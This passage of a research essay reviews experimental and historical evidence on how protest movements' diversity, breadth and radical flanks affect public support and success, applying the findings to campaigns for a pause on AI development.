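Most of these experiments tested one kind of diversity, in which members of the majority join a minority's protest. In *The politics of allyship* (2024), Manekin, Mitts and Zeira studied this in a national survey experiment on Black Lives Matter. When a sizeable share of the protesters were white, white Americans approved of the protest more, thought it less violent and were more willing to join. Black Americans showed no significant backlash, and most thought white participants useful to the movement. In the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *The Role of Allies in Advancing Social Movements* (2024), however, Manekin acknowledged valid concerns about allies becoming too prominent.

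A pause campaign would usually make the opposite change. If its marchers are mostly white men, as at the San Francisco march that Transformer's reporter described, becoming more diverse means adding women and people from ethnic minorities. White viewers liked Black Lives Matter protests better with white people in them, but this does not imply that adding Black people to a white crowd would have the same effect. Majority audiences could simply be more comfortable with crowds that include the majority, which would explain both this result and the ratings of violence. Non-white viewers might identify more with a mixed pause march, while some white viewers might find it more threatening. The experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

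There are two reasons to expect only a small penalty. A pause march is not about race, and in the American data the gap between Black and white protesters was narrower when the protest was about layoffs than when it was about racism. A mixed crowd would also include many white people. A small penalty caused by observers' prejudice would be a poor reason to recruit fewer people from minorities, especially if they made the march larger. Still, campaigners should not be promised that every increase in diversity will make the public warmer.

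Adding women looks like a safer choice on Naunov's evidence. Campaigners also hope to attract more older people, trade unionists, religious believers and conservatives, but the experiments on race and gender provide little evidence about these groups. Observers could respond to similarity in age or religion in the same way, but the size of the effect might be quite different. None of these experiments tests Lohmann's idea that unlikely protesters are especially informative.

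### First reactions and lasting effects

All these experiments measure what people think or intend shortly after reading an article, seeing a photograph or watching a clip. These reactions can be fragile. In Wouters and Walgrave's experiment, politicians agreed with the protesters about 0.6 points less when they saw a clip second rather than first, probably because the novelty had worn off. No single feature of the protest made as large a difference. An effect of 0.3 points might disappear by the next day or build up over years of similar marches, and a single session cannot show which. It also cannot show whether a politician who says she would consider asking a parliamentary question will ask it, or whether any law will change.

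Participants in an experiment also have to pay attention, whereas most real protests never reach the television news. When one does, lobbyists and opposing campaigns may respond. A protest's composition might affect how far news of it spreads. Manekin and colleagues analysed tens of thousands of social media images from the 2020 protests and found that those showing white people attracted more engagement and sharing. However, users did not see the images at random, so other differences between the images may explain this.

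The numbers from studies of asylum and policing protests also can't safely be applied to AI. De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem found that Dutch respondents supported an identical protest action more when the movement behind it was critical of environmental policy than when it was pro-environment, so reactions depend on the cause as well as the conduct. Wouters and Walgrave expected protest to have more influence on newer issues than on asylum, where politicians had already made up their minds. If they are right, the features of a pause march could matter more than their results suggest, at least until AI becomes as partisan as asylum.

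## Broad and narrow movements compared in the historical record

The records of past movements show whether campaigners got what they wanted, which experiments cannot show. But movements were not randomly assigned to be broad or narrow, as participants in the experiments were assigned to conditions, so a broad movement that won may also have differed in other ways from a narrow one that lost.

### Campaigns to overthrow governments

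Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or secede from a country. More than a hundred were mainly non-violent. The book's opening chapter, *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, defines a successful campaign as one that achieved its whole goal within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. The Greek resistance to the Nazis does not count as a full success, because the Germans left as a result of the Allied victory. An earlier article with the same title as the book (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) put the success rate of major non-violent campaigns at 53%, against 26% for violent ones. The exception was secession, where four of 41 violent campaigns succeeded and no non-violent ones did.

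Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference largely to participation. People can join a boycott without having a weapon, going into hiding or being willing to kill, so non-violent campaigns attract more people, and more kinds of people. If participants differ in sex, age, religion, ethnicity and class, a government cannot easily isolate them, and must either tolerate the campaign or repress almost everyone. Its soldiers and officials also become more likely to change sides. In the Philippines, communist guerrillas fought the dictatorship of Ferdinand Marcos for years without success. In 1986, crowds that included nuns and priests surrounded the barracks where rebel soldiers were sheltering and kept loyal troops away, and Marcos soon fled.

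This explanation is plausible, but the gap between 53% and 26% is between unarmed and armed campaigns. It does not measure the effect of diversity, since a non-violent campaign can be large and still draw most of its members from one class or region.

### The 3.5% rule

Activists know this research mainly through the 3.5% rule, which Chenoweth presented in a talk in 2013. In its original form, the rule holds that no government has survived a campaign whose peak participation reached 3.5% of the population. Peak participation means the number of people at a single event, usually a mass demonstration, not everyone who ever took part. In Britain, 3.5% would be about 2.4 million people, compared with the roughly 300 who joined the AI march at King's Cross in February 2026.

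Chenoweth has since added many qualifications. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, first published in 2020, calls the figure a description of past movements and not necessarily a prescription for future ones. There is at least one clear exception, the uprising that began in Bahrain in 2011, which failed even though more than 6% of the population took part. Most successful non-violent movements, meanwhile, won without reaching 3.5%. Chenoweth thinks that momentum, organisation, leadership and staying power probably matter about as much as turnout, and that a movement often needs them before it can attract a crowd that large.

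Commons Library, an online collection of resources for activists, quotes two further warnings from Chenoweth, that the rule may not apply to movements for reform and that nobody knows whether it will hold once campaigners deliberately aim for the threshold. Aiming for it could well make the rule fail, because movements that got 3.5% of a country onto the streets had usually done years of organising and training, and had many more sympathisers who stayed at home. A campaign that gathered the same number of people through a viral appeal would lack that organisation. Social media have made it easier to gather a crowd this way, as PBS (2023) pointed out. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) raises the related question of what circumstances allow so many people to protest peacefully. A government that cannot or will not stop millions of people from marching may already be close to giving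 way.

Extinction Rebellion, one of the climate groups whose methods Stop AI borrowed, adopted the rule anyway. Matthews (2020), writing as a member of the group, argued in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* that this was a mistake, and that it led the group to concentrate on mass disruption in capital cities when other strategies might have worked better.

### Why toppling a government is a poor guide to changing a policy

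Matthews's main objection was that Chenoweth and Stephan studied campaigns against autocrats and occupying armies, whereas Extinction Rebellion works in liberal democracies. The objection applies equally to campaigners for an AI pause.

Chenoweth and Stephan deliberately left out reform movements. They wanted a hard test for non-violence, so they chose goals that people usually associate with armed struggle. Success is also easier to recognise when the goal is to remove a dictator. PBS noted that the data exclude movements over civil rights, women's suffrage and animal cruelty, where it is harder to say who won. A pause treaty would be easy enough to recognise, but campaigners might instead get a licensing law, a six-month delay or a treaty that half the relevant countries sign, and researchers would disagree about how to score any of these.

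The data also exclude most of what pause groups do, because Chenoweth and Stephan define resistance as action outside normal political channels. That definition rules out voting, lobbying and interest-group organising, so a finding about general strikes and mass defiance is weak evidence about whether PauseAI's meetings with legislators work.

Diversity also matters for different reasons in a dictatorship, where it protects protesters from repression and encourages soldiers to disobey. PauseAI marches with police permission and does not need soldiers to change sides. The nearest equivalent to a defecting general might be a senior researcher or chief executive at an AI company who publicly supports a pause, and it is not obvious that having more pensioners or churchgoers at a march would persuade one to do so.

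Mass uprisings work differently against a democracy than against a dictator. UNU-WIDER's *Democracies are no longer immune to revolution*, which draws on protests in Lebanon and Iraq, explains that protesters against a dictator can unite around removing one person. In the two democracies, officials could swap positions without power changing hands, so protesters found it harder to agree on a goal or know when they had reached it.

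Finally, the data contain only campaigns that grew large enough for historians to notice. Chenoweth and Stephan acknowledge this, and reply that it affects violent and non-violent campaigns alike. That is a reasonable defence of their comparison, but it makes the data less useful to a small group estimating its own chances. The data would exclude a campaign of PauseAI's present size, along with the many others that stayed that small and disappeared.

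### Which groups protest, and in what combination

Later researchers recorded who took part in these campaigns, which gives more direct evidence about breadth. *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) identifies the social group that dominated each major movement against a regime from 1900 to 2006. Democracy was most likely to follow when industrial workers dominated. Urban middle-class movements also did fairly well, although the evidence for them was weaker, and peasant movements rarely led to democratic reform. Dahlum and colleagues think that workers often had a strong interest in democracy and could fight for it by coordinating through unions, social democratic parties and international labour networks.

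This suggests that who belongs to a movement can matter more than how varied its members are. A movement of factory workers could halt an economy in a way that a more mixed movement without them could not. For frontier AI, the researchers and engineers who build it probably have comparable power, as do the people who make its chips and supply its electricity. The founding community is narrow, but it includes an unusual number of the researchers. If a few hundred of them stopped work together, they might put more pressure on a company than many thousands of marchers with no connection to it. Those who quit one by one, as some have, exert less pressure because the company can replace them.

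*Joining forces* (Dahlum 2023) tests whether social diversity helped campaigns against regimes succeed, using data from 1900 to 2013 on how far peasants, industrial workers, public employees, military employees, the urban middle classes and religious or ethnic groups took part in each campaign. Socially diverse movements were more likely to bring down authoritarian governments, and their larger size did not explain the difference. In El Salvador, for example, a 1932 campaign against President Martínez drew mainly on peasants and failed. Twelve years later, a coalition of peasants, industrial workers, public employees and the middle classes overthrew him.

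Dahlum's result is the best historical evidence that a movement of varied supporters is more effective than an equally large movement of similar ones. It also fits the earlier finding about workers, since a coalition of many groups is more likely to include one that the government cannot do without. Dahlum suggests that diverse movements can disrupt several parts of the economy at once and that their members are more likely to know people inside the regime. Pause campaigners might benefit similarly from knowing people in several parties, ministries and companies, but supporters in most professions have no obvious way to disrupt AI development.

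A broad coalition can be fragile even when it wins. *The Semblance of Democratic Revolution* (2013), by the political scientist Mark Beissinger, examines Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004, in which huge crowds overturned a rigged presidential election. Surveys showed that most participants were only weakly committed to the democratic ideals that the revolution was supposed to represent. They disagreed about major policies and were united mainly by opposition to the people in power, reinforced by a shared cultural identity. Beissinger called this a negative coalition and argued that assembling it so quickly from such different people helped make the politics that followed unstable. Dahlum expected similar trouble but found that, on average, diverse movements were more likely to lead to democratic institutions, in both the short and the long run.

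Beissinger's warning may matter more for a pause than for a revolution. A president who has fled the country rarely returns, but a pause must last, perhaps for decades, even though companies and governments have strong reasons to end it. Supporters who joined because they disliked technology billionaires might lose interest once the law had passed or the billionaires had offered them something else.

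### Whether breadth causes success

A movement's breadth can be a result of its success as well as a cause. *The Pillars of Protest*, a review of research on protest and democracy by Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen, explains that bystanders are more likely to join a movement that seems likely to succeed. The Romanian revolution of 1989 started as a small protest in the city of Timișoara. More people joined as the government weakened, some of the security forces changed sides, and after about a week the army withdrew its support for the government. Anyone who surveyed the crowds on the last day would have found people of all kinds, many of whom had stayed at home until protesting looked safe or worthwhile.

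A hypothetical example shows how comparing the success rates of broad and narrow movements can mislead. Suppose 100 movements all start with a narrow base. Forty face a government so weak that they will win whatever happens, and the other 60 will lose whatever happens. New groups join 30 of the 40 future winners, because they can see that the government is failing, but only ten of the 60 future losers. Of the 40 movements that became broad, 30 win (75%). Of the 60 that stayed narrow, ten win (about 17%). Breadth seems to make victory more than four times as likely, although it had no effect on any of the outcomes.

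Dahlum's adjustment for size does not fully solve this problem. Of two equally large movements, one may attract a wider range of people because its opponent is visibly weaker. An economic crisis can also broaden a movement by angering many different groups, while leaving the government short of money to pay its soldiers. Defections raise a similar difficulty. Dahl and colleagues cite an estimate that non-violent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed if they produced large-scale defections in the security forces. Some of those defections must have caused governments to fall, but others presumably came after the government had already lost.

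Historians' sources may also exaggerate how broad successful movements were. In Chenoweth and Stephan's account of East Timor's struggle against Indonesia, a member of the resistance recalls that "the whole population fought for independence, even Indonesians". After a victory, supporters have good reason to remember it that way, and opponents to keep quiet or claim they helped, whereas failed movements leave fewer such stories.

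The bias can also make a strategy look worse than it is. Matthews describes research by the sociologist Sarah Soule on American students in the 1980s who built replica shantytowns to persuade their colleges to sell investments linked to South Africa. Colleges with shantytowns sold more slowly than those without. The shantytowns may have been useless or even harmful, but students may also have built them mainly where college trustees were most stubborn. Movements might likewise look for new allies because their old approach has failed. In that case, comparing broad and narrow movements would make breadth seem less useful than it is.

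A movement's breadth is a more plausible cause of its victory if the movement was already broad when its prospects were poor. Even then, one victory does not show that the campaign guaranteed the result or was necessary for it.

### Protest and lobbying in democracies

Research on laws and legislators is more relevant to a pause than research on revolutions. In *The Advantage of Disadvantage* (2022), the political scientist LaGina Gause argued that American legislators respond more to protests by groups with few resources, such as people on low incomes and ethnic minorities, than to protests by affluent white people. Protesting is harder for these groups, so their turnout is better evidence of how much they care. Gause found that members of Congress were more likely to vote in line with protesters' demands when the protesters came from such groups.

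This gives Lohmann's signalling model some support from real votes. A well-paid programmer who marches on a Saturday gives up an afternoon, while a care worker may give up a day's wages. Working-class marchers could therefore help a pause campaign more than the same number of lawyers and doctors, even though either group would make it more diverse. However, Gause's evidence comes largely from civil rights and related issues, on which disadvantaged protesters were often demanding better treatment for themselves. Gause's data cannot show whether legislators would be less impressed if these protesters marched about human extinction, or more impressed because it was so unexpected.

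In *When Diversity Works* (2019), Wiebke Marie Junk examined lobbying coalitions on 50 policy issues in five European countries. Coalitions that brought together different kinds of interests, such as businesses and citizens' groups, did better on prominent issues, but Junk found no such advantage on less prominent issues. Politicians presumably care more about signs of wide support when many people are watching. On a technical question that few people follow, a diverse coalition still has to spend time agreeing on a position, and gets little in return.

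If the same is true of AI, the value of unusual allies has probably grown since 2023, when far fewer people were paying attention. It may also depend on the demand. A joint statement by churches, unions and scientists could help a public campaign for a treaty, but add little to a private discussion of how much computation should trigger a safety review.

Taking up more issues is riskier. In *The Risk of Occupying a Broad Niche for Environmental Social Movement Organizations* (2019), Susan Olzak and Erik Johnson studied American environmental organisations and concluded that covering a broad range of issues endangered an organisation's survival. A group that works on many issues has to compete with specialists on each one, and potential members and donors may not understand what it is for. This agrees with Mueller's finding that crowds with a coherent purpose win more concessions, although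 Olzak and Johnson measured survival, which is different from success in changing policy.

A movement can avoid this risk and still have varied allies. Environmental, religious and labour groups can each keep their own subject and campaign together on a single demand. The joint march by PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug came close to this.

### The American climate bill of 2009

In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the failure of US climate legislation in 2010 on the lack of an organised popular base. A bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits had passed the House of Representatives by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, but Senate leaders gave up on a similar measure a year later without holding a vote. Skocpol argued that supporters had relied too heavily on negotiations in Washington. The US Climate Action Partnership, an alliance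 of large environmental organisations and companies such as General Electric and Duke Energy, had negotiated a compromise that it expected both parties to accept. When conservative activists turned Republican voters against the idea, its supporters had no comparable network to press senators in their own states.

The campaign was very broad in one sense, because it brought together environmentalists and energy companies, a surprising alliance that politicians might have been expected to notice. But most of the allies were professional organisations that brought few committed voters with them. A pause campaign could repeat this mistake by collecting endorsements from well-known scientists, bishops and union leaders whose followers have never heard of it.

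Skocpol contrasted the climate bill with health care reform, which became law in March 2010. Its supporters included Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community organisations with staff and volunteers in many states. Organisation may explain some of the difference in outcome, but the bills also differed in what they offered voters. Democrats had wanted to expand health insurance for decades, and their bill offered millions of people something they could use. A limit on emissions would have raised energy prices for most voters during a deep recession, and some Democratic senators represented coal-producing states. Better organisation might have kept the climate bill alive for longer without winning it the 60 votes it needed. An AI pause would face a similar difficulty, because its main benefit would be the absence of a disaster.

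### The Anti-Saloon League

Prohibition shows how much a movement with a narrow base can achieve. The Anti-Saloon League began in Ohio in 1893 and spread across the United States, drawing its members and money mainly from Methodist, Baptist and other Protestant churches. It had much less success with Catholics, recent immigrants and the industrial working class of the big cities. Even so, a constitutional amendment banning the manufacture and sale of alcohol won the required two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress in 1917, and the required three-quarters of the states had ratified it by January 1919.

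The Anti-Saloon League judged politicians only on whether they would vote against alcohol. It supported candidates of either party who would, including those who drank, and tried to defeat those who would not. In 1905, it campaigned against Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, after he weakened one of its bills. Herrick lost, although other Republicans won state offices the same day.

This works because many elections are close. Suppose a candidate expects to win 52% to 48%. If three voters in every hundred switch to the opponent, the candidate loses 49% to 51%. A group that reliably controls those three votes can matter more to the candidate than a majority who vaguely prefer the group's policy but will vote on something else. The polls that showed most Americans in favour of an AI pause did not show how many would change their vote over it.

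The League had help. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union had campaigned against alcohol for decades. The federal income tax, introduced in 1913, made the government less dependent on alcohol taxes, and the First World War turned many people against the brewers, who were often German-American. Still, success probably did not create the League's base, because its network of churches was in place long before national Prohibition looked achievable.

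Pause campaigners who want to stay narrow should be cautious about taking comfort from this example. The League was narrow in religion, but it was enormous and had congregations in most of the places that elected members of Congress. The founding community is narrow in outlook, small and concentrated in a few cities. Even a completely unified vote in San Francisco would influence very few seats. To copy the League, a campaign would need supporters in hundreds of districts, and it could hardly find them without becoming more varied in class, age and region.

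Prohibition also lasted only until 1933. Large parts of the population had never accepted it, drinkers found ways around it, and the Depression made the jobs and tax revenue from legal alcohol more attractive. This suggests that a committed minority may be able to pass a law that it cannot keep in force, which would be a serious problem for a pause intended to last until AI developers can meet demanding safety conditions.

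### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops had more varied allies and won a halt that more closely resembles an AI pause. They had questioned the technology since the 1980s, when few voters or politicians were interested. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several governments banned GM crops that the EU had already approved, supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products, and in June 1999 five governments announced that they would block further approvals. The EU approved no new GM crops for several years.

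The campaign brought together environmental organisations, consumer groups, religious groups and farmers, but it did not depend on huge demonstrations. Small stunts attracted a lot of coverage, such as when protesters dressed as superheroes occupied offices of the biotechnology company Monsanto. The campaign was also helped by luck, in the form of two events that had no direct connection with GM crops. The mad cow disease crisis in 1996 made people suspicious of official assurances about food, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep drew attention to genetic engineering the following year. Existing groups were ready to use the alarm these events caused.

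The effect of this broad alliance is hard to separate from that of the food scares, which could have turned the public and politicians against GM crops on their own. Political allies were clearly important, however. Green parties were in government in France from 1997 and in Germany from 1998, and sympathetic politicians from other parties held office elsewhere. These allies could turn public unease into national bans, and EU rules allowed a minority of countries to delay decisions for the whole EU.

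A few friendly governments were enough to stop GM crop approvals in Europe, but AI pause campaigners would need allies in more places, because a few governments that refused to take part could defeat a global pause. Monsanto and its competitors continued to sell GM seeds in the United States throughout the European halt, and by 2018 American farmers were growing more than 70 million hectares of GM crops, compared with less than 0.1 million in the EU. European consumers who wanted to avoid GM food could still do so. A similar split over AI would not protect Europe from the risk that most concerns PauseAI, because an uncontrollable system built in California or China could threaten people everywhere.

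## Experiments on how radical flanks affect moderate groups

Radicals and moderates influence each other, which makes it hard to tell from history whether radicals help. Simpson and colleagues point out that a radical group may adopt extreme tactics because a moderate rival is winning the public's attention and support. A historian could then credit the radicals with the moderates' success. Dasch and colleagues note that activists may also turn to violence in desperation because their campaign is unpopular. The radicals would then get the blame for a failure that came before the violence. Experimenters avoid both problems by deciding what the radicals do and who reads about it.

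### A small gain for moderates and a larger loss for radicals

Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. In the first, 1,116 participants, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, read about two fictional animal-rights groups, one after the other. The experimenters varied the first group's demand and tactics separately, creating four versions. This group wanted either better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating, or an end to all use of animal products. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic and the entrances to meat producers' offices, threw blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers.

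Everyone then read the same description of People Against Cruelty to Animals, a moderate group whose demonstrations consisted mostly of singing, chanting and speeches. On a seven-point scale, average support for the group was 5.01 among people who had first read about peaceful tactics and 5.25 among those who had first read about radical ones.

The climate experiment tested the same idea with 1,656 participants. This time Simpson and colleagues published their predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data. Members of an invented group called Climate Action Today either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The moderate group, Global Warming Warning, lobbied governments and demonstrated peacefully. The radical tactics raised support for Global Warming Warning from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale, and stated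 willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions from 48.9 to 53.1.

The gain in support was small, about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment. If one person were picked at random from each condition, the one who read about radical tactics would support the moderate group more strongly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics had no effect. The radicals lost much more support than the moderates gained. In the animal-rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, or roughly half a standard deviation. PauseAI might accept that trade-off, since it does not need people to like Stop AI, but it is less attractive for the movement as a whole, especially if many people only ever hear about Stop AI.

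The size of the effect did not depend on participants' political party. Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to hold the radicals' conduct against the moderates, although Simpson and colleagues had thought they might be. This is mildly encouraging for pause groups that want supporters in both parties.

The participants' other answers fit the contrast explanation. After reading about radical tactics, people rated the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more, and these two changes statistically accounted for the rise in support. As in Wouters's experiments, though, identification may be a result of support as well as a cause. There is also a hint of assimilation in the climate experiment, where participants estimated how much other people supported the moderate group. After controlling for these estimates, the remaining direct effect of radical tactics on support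 was negative.

No participant in either experiment read about the moderate group alone. The results therefore show what might happen to PauseAI if another group in the same movement switched from marching to blockades, not what might happen if a new group appeared.

### When the demand is radical too

Simpson and colleagues concluded that a radical flank's tactics help moderates and that its demands have little effect. This is true on average, but the results for the four separate conditions include a detail relevant to AI. The table shows support for the moderate group in each condition.

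| Experiment and flank's demand | Flank uses moderate tactics | Flank uses radical tactics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights, moderate demand | 4.90 | 5.32 | 0.42 |
| Animal rights, radical demand | 5.12 | 5.17 | 0.05 |
| Climate, moderate demand | 68.4 | 73.5 | 5.1 |
| Climate, radical demand | 70.2 | 72.8 | 2.6 |

Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, so the relevant rows are those with a radical demand. In the animal-rights experiment, an abolitionist group's use of blockades and more extreme tactics gave the moderates almost no extra benefit. If the demand made no difference to the effect of tactics, a gap as large as the one between 0.42 and 0.05 would arise by chance about six times in a hundred (P = 0.064), just short of the usual standard for significance. The climate experiment found a gap in the same direction, but it could easily be due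 to chance (P = 0.366). These results are a weak reason to doubt that Stop AI's blockades help PauseAI.

However, moderate groups did better beside a group with radical demands and tactics than beside one that was moderate in both, by 0.27 points in the animal-rights experiment and 4.4 points in the climate experiment. Stop AI might therefore make PauseAI look more reasonable than a second group like PauseAI would, even if Stop AI's blockades add little to the effect of its demand for a ban.

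How a radical demand affects support for the group that makes it should interest PauseAI more directly. Calling for an end to all use of animals reduced support for the animal-rights group from 4.46 to 2.53, twice the drop that radical tactics caused. A lawful group can therefore be unpopular because of its demands alone. Calling for an AI pause probably wouldn't reduce support by the same amount, because few people want to give up all animal products, while majorities in American polls have favoured a pause. The moderate groups in these experiments asked for fairly mild things, such as public awareness, so neither experiment tested whether radicals can help a group like PauseAI, which obeys the law but wants to halt an industry.

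### Attempts to find the effect again

Dasch and colleagues ran their experiments before Simpson and colleagues' results appeared, so the experiments provide an independent check on those results. Each participant read an invented newspaper article about two environmental groups. In some versions both groups were peaceful, in some both were violent, and in the rest the larger group was peaceful and the smaller one violent. This design also tests whether radicals lose support when they appear alongside moderates.

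The British experiment had 485 participants and concerned a university that was cutting back on sustainable food. The peaceful group held a demonstration and emailed staff and students. In the violent version, the other group harassed people who ignored its petition, and its demonstration left a security guard injured. Support for the peaceful group rose from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale when the other group was violent, a gain of 0.50 standard deviations. Support for the violent group was about equally low whether it was paired with moderates or with other radicals.

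The American experiment, with 455 participants and a dispute over fracking in Utah, gave almost the opposite result. The moderates' gain was only 0.16 standard deviations and not statistically significant, while support for the smaller violent group was 0.54 standard deviations lower when the other group was moderate than when it was also violent. People who were more sympathetic than average to environmentalism supported the moderates about half a point more when the other group was violent, and unsympathetic people did not. However, the difference between sympathetic and unsympathetic people was not significant (P = 0.107), so this is weak evidence that radicals help moderates only with people who already agree with them.

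Dasch and colleagues suggest that the American result may have been weaker because the fracking article described the two groups as former allies who had split over tactics, while the British article mentioned no shared past. If so, this is bad news for PauseAI, which says Stop AI's founders left it for much the same reason. But the experiments also differed in country, cause and tactics, any of which could explain the difference.

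*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) gave the British experiment's scenario to 127 Americans and did not reproduce the effect, finding a difference in support of just 0.03 standard deviations. Kane chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.50, and the result makes an effect that large unlikely in this population. It is much weaker evidence against the effect of 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found, because an experiment needs about 1,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Kane's participants were also less conservative than the British ones and included fewer women.

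The most serious contrary evidence comes from France. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 people, who were exposed to a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport, damage to infrastructure, or none of these. The extreme actions did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,600 participants, enough to detect an effect of around 0.1 standard deviations. A small sample is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of a gain, though it could explain the lack of one in Kane's study.

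*Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) also found no effect on moderates in an experiment with 1,698 people in Germany. The experiment used news reports about a climate protest beside the transport ministry in Berlin. The activists either demonstrated in the park next door or blocked the street, and in a further version an angry driver attacked them. Because the place and the cause stayed the same, the experiment isolated the effect of the blockade better than most experiments do. None of the reports changed how people felt about Fridays for Future, the moderate youth movement, or how likely they were to vote for any major party.

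But the reports did not change people's feelings about Last Generation either, although it was the German group best known for gluing its members to roads. A report that doesn't change opinion of the radicals is unlikely to change opinion of the moderates. Most Germans had seen months of coverage by June 2023, when the experiment took place, and 23% of those who read about the demonstration in the park wrongly remembered a blocked street. The result may show only that one more article changes little once people have made up their minds. Far fewer people have heard of the AI groups, so those groups' reputations should be easier to improve or damage.

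### Moderates who criticise the radicals

Some of the disagreement may be due to differences in what the moderates say about the radicals. *They’re going too far* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults. The experiment used translated versions of Simpson and colleagues' climate texts and added a statement in which the moderate group either endorsed the other group's actions or distanced itself from them.

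According to the experiment's *Supplementary Material*, support for moderates who distanced themselves from the other group was much higher when that group was radical (4.60 on a seven-point scale) than when it was peaceful (3.72). For moderates who endorsed the other group, support was 3.96 when it was radical and 3.84 when it was peaceful, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People also thought the moderates who distanced themselves were warmer and more competent when the other group was radical.

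Moderate groups that endorsed the radicals did not get this gain, but they were no less popular than those that endorsed a peaceful group. That is surprising, since endorsement ought to be the easiest way to acquire guilt by association. Moderate groups that distanced themselves from another peaceful group got slightly less support than those that endorsed it, and people thought them less warm. On this evidence, PauseAI might benefit from publicly rejecting sabotage or violence, but it would probably not gain from criticising another lawful pause group.

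The Austrian moderates always either endorsed the radicals or distanced themselves from them, while the moderates in Simpson and colleagues' experiment said nothing about them. Those silent moderates gained 0.14, which is between the Austrian results for endorsing and distancing. The next table lists the estimates with approximate ranges. A range that includes zero means the radicals may have had no effect.

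| Experiment | People compared | Moderate group's position | Gain for moderates, in standard deviations | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | Silent | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.26 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | Silent | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.23 |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | 319 | Silent | 0.50 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Dasch and colleagues, United States | 305 | Silent, after a split | 0.16 | −0.06 to 0.38 |
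| Kane, United States | 127 | Silent | 0.03 | −0.32 to 0.38 |
| *They’re going too far*, Austria | About 700 | Distancing | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.63 |
| *They’re going too far*, Austria | About 700 | Endorsing | 0.07 | −0.08 to 0.22 |

Apart from the British result, the estimates for silent moderates are compatible with a gain of about 0.1 to 0.2. The French experiment suggests that the gain may be even smaller outside the settings where researchers first found it.

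Chamberlain and Madsen reviewed the wider literature in 2025, including work on real movements. According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, they concluded that radical flanks usually have some effect on moderates, that many studies find a positive one, and that a negative one is more likely when radicals use violence. But several of the experiments found that moderates gained even when the radical group threw stones or injured people. Perhaps people who hear about real violence distinguish between the groups less carefully than participants who have just read a description of each. The review also can't show how common the effect is, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that don't.

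### Effects on the cause

A radical flank could make a moderate group more popular while making the policy it wants less popular. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on how extreme protest, such as blocking highways and vandalising property, affects support for a movement and its cause. The movements included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. People supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its central cause less. These effects varied little with people's ideology or previous opinion of the issue.

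Feinberg and colleagues found that observers thought the extreme actions were immoral, so they felt less emotionally connected to the movement, identified with it less and then supported it less. But the same actions can raise awareness and put pressure on institutions, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. Activists are not necessarily aware of this trade-off, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, which describes a pilot study of 121 activists. The school suggests that protesters who block a road should at least hold up signs explaining why the matter is urgent.

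The Rotman School of Management also reports a suggestion that a little-known movement might begin with extreme action and become more moderate later. This seems to suit pause groups, which are still little known, but it assumes that the public will forget the early tactics once they have served their purpose. None of the six experiments could test that assumption. The AI groups also have no common leadership that could tell Stop AI when to become more moderate.

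Later experiments disagree about whether extreme protest damages the cause. In the French experiment, extreme actions reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and more extreme actions reduced it more. Simpson and colleagues found no such reduction in either of their experiments. In Germany, Joly and colleagues found that the blockade reduced approval of the protesters' actions from 8.0 to 5.9 on an eleven-point scale but left support for their demands almost unchanged. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, a 2025 article in Anthropocene, describes research in which extreme protests created antipathy towards the groups responsible but may have increased concern about climate change.

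Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from the most realistic test, a trial in the United Kingdom that used real news articles. The team collected every mainstream news article about disruptive environmental protest over two years and drew 100 at random, with more widely read articles more likely to be chosen. Many were about Just Stop Oil. The team gave each of 2,573 people one article to read and compared their answers with those of 649 people who read nothing.

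The proportion who named the environment as one of the country's main problems rose by 13%, from a baseline of 13%. Support for three environmental policies rose by 3% from 47%, and the proportion who considered themselves environmentalists fell by 5% from 54%. Neither concern about climate change nor intentions to act measurably changed. The changes are probably in percentage points, because a trial of this size could hardly detect the much smaller changes that relative percentages would imply. If so, the proportion naming the environment doubled to about 26%.

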